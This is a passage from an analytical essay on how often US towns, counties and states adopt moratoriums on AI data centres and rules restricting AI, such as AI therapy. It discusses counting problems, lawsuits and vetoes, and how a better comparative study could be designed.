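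The actual counts for data centres don't even show whether states or local governments are more likely to act. Adhikari counts 295 local governments, including counties, that had adopted or extended a moratorium. That is 0.8% of the country's roughly 38,700 counties, municipalities and townships, but 3% of the 9,700 or so cities and counties that GatherGov lists in its coverage. New York was the only state with a statewide moratorium, which makes 2% of states, and a second state would double that share. States therefore look either more than twice as likely to act as local governments or less likely, depending on what we assume about the places whose meetings nobody checked.

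We could also count the people who live under each rule. New York's order covers about 20 million people. The 295 local governments would need an average of about 68,000 residents each to match that.

Local governments seem to adopt moratoriums at a higher rate than states if we count only places that considered one. Adhikari found some discussion in 1,030 jurisdictions, of which 295, or 29%, had adopted or extended a moratorium. According to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*, legislators had introduced moratorium bills in at least 15 states by August, so one state's adoption is a rate of about 7%. But a single legislator can introduce a bill that has no chance, and a single resident can raise the subject at a council meeting, so these figures mix serious attempts with hopeless ones. Adhikari also counted only nine outright rejections, probably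 because councils seldom vote on a proposal they expect to fail.

The same problem affects comparisons between small and large towns. About three-quarters of American municipalities have fewer than 5,000 residents. If 200 municipalities refused data centres and half of them were this small, about 0.7% of the small towns would have refused, compared with 2.1% of the others. Counting refusals alone could make the two groups seem equally likely to refuse.

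That gap might not show that large towns are better at refusing either, because many small towns never receive a proposal for lack of land or electricity. Bommarito found that moratoriums cluster where developers want to build, with 35 in Ohio, 34 in Michigan and 24 in Georgia by April 2026, including a few still pending. The fairest comparison would be among towns that had to respond to similar projects.

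The numbers are even less informative for rules that protect human judgment. Illinois and Nevada alone make up 4% of states, and 4% of municipalities would be 780, while Somerville had only a draft. But towns generally cannot license therapists, so it makes little sense to count the other 19,499 municipalities as having failed to restrict AI therapy.

### Leaders, lawsuits and time limits

A small population does not reduce the number of officials who can block a rule. Bloomington's mayor stopped an ordinance that every council member present had supported. Maine's governor vetoed a statewide data centre moratorium in April, while New York's governor imposed one by executive order. In each case, one official decided the outcome, although New York has about 250 times as many people as Bloomington.

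Leaders can also start a refusal. Jeffery wrote Lochbuie's proposal herself, and the public meeting about it drew more people than she had ever seen. But residents overwhelmingly supported the moratorium, so another official might have proposed it if she hadn't. Bloomington is a better example of a leader's influence, because no local project had forced the council to consider superintelligence. Its ordinance depended much more on Rollo's interest in the subject.

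Most local moratoriums are too recent to show whether they will last. Bommarito could date 213 of the moratoriums in his inventory, which also covers some on solar farms and batteries. Local governments adopted 130 of the 213 in the first four months of 2026. Among those with a stated length, the median was one year. A moratorium's expiry will not necessarily mean that the town gave in, because many places use the time to write permanent rules. Mason, Michigan, planned a 90-day pause and created a new type of zoning district less than five weeks into it.

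Lawsuits have ended some refusals much sooner. Olive Branch, Mississippi, overturned its moratorium almost immediately after a developer sued. Hill County, Texas, which has roughly 37,000 residents, rescinded its moratorium after a developer sued for $100 million. The claim amounted to about $2,700 per resident, a far heavier burden than it would have been for a large state.

Monterey Park, California, put a permanent ban to a public vote because the council expected a voter-approved ban to be harder to challenge in court than an ordinance. Residents approved it in June by 10,321 votes to 1,362, and only another public vote can now reverse it. The city is medium-sized, with about 60,000 residents, and a state that allows referendums could use the same method.

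A rule with a later expiry date, or none at all, is not always more secure. The dockworkers' contract runs for almost six years, and the union can strike again when it expires. The EU's high-risk duties have no expiry date, but lawmakers postponed them before they took effect. The dockworkers are protected because they can still impose heavy costs on employers. A town may have no comparable leverage if its supporters stop organizing after the vote.

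### What would make a better test?

A better test would begin with every local government that received a proposal for a data centre, including those that approved it without much debate. Researchers would record each one's population, legal powers and electricity prices, the size of the project, and how many people lived near the site. They could then check whether smaller places refused similar projects more often, and whether those refusals lasted five years. Because towns copy one another, the analysis would have to give a cluster of neighbouring towns less weight than the same number of unconnected ones.

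If 3% of small towns and 5% of larger ones refused, researchers would need about 1,500 independent towns in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard test. The United States has enough municipalities for such a study, though perhaps not enough with proposals, and it has too few states to run the same test on them.

Developers may also avoid towns where they expect resistance. If small towns have a reputation for refusing, only the most welcoming ones will receive proposals, and small towns in general will look more compliant than they are. Researchers could reduce this bias by studying sites that developers chose mainly for an existing power line or substation.

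Even a good study of data centres would only show who can turn away an unpopular building. To learn whether small societies are better at keeping people in their jobs, researchers would need to follow hospitals, schools and other employers in places with and without rules restricting AI, and record how many people each employer kept, whether those people still made the decisions, and how many customers left for a rival that used AI. The AI therapy laws in Illinois and Nevada could provide an early test, because researchers could compare the number of therapists and the treatment they provide with those in neighbouring states.
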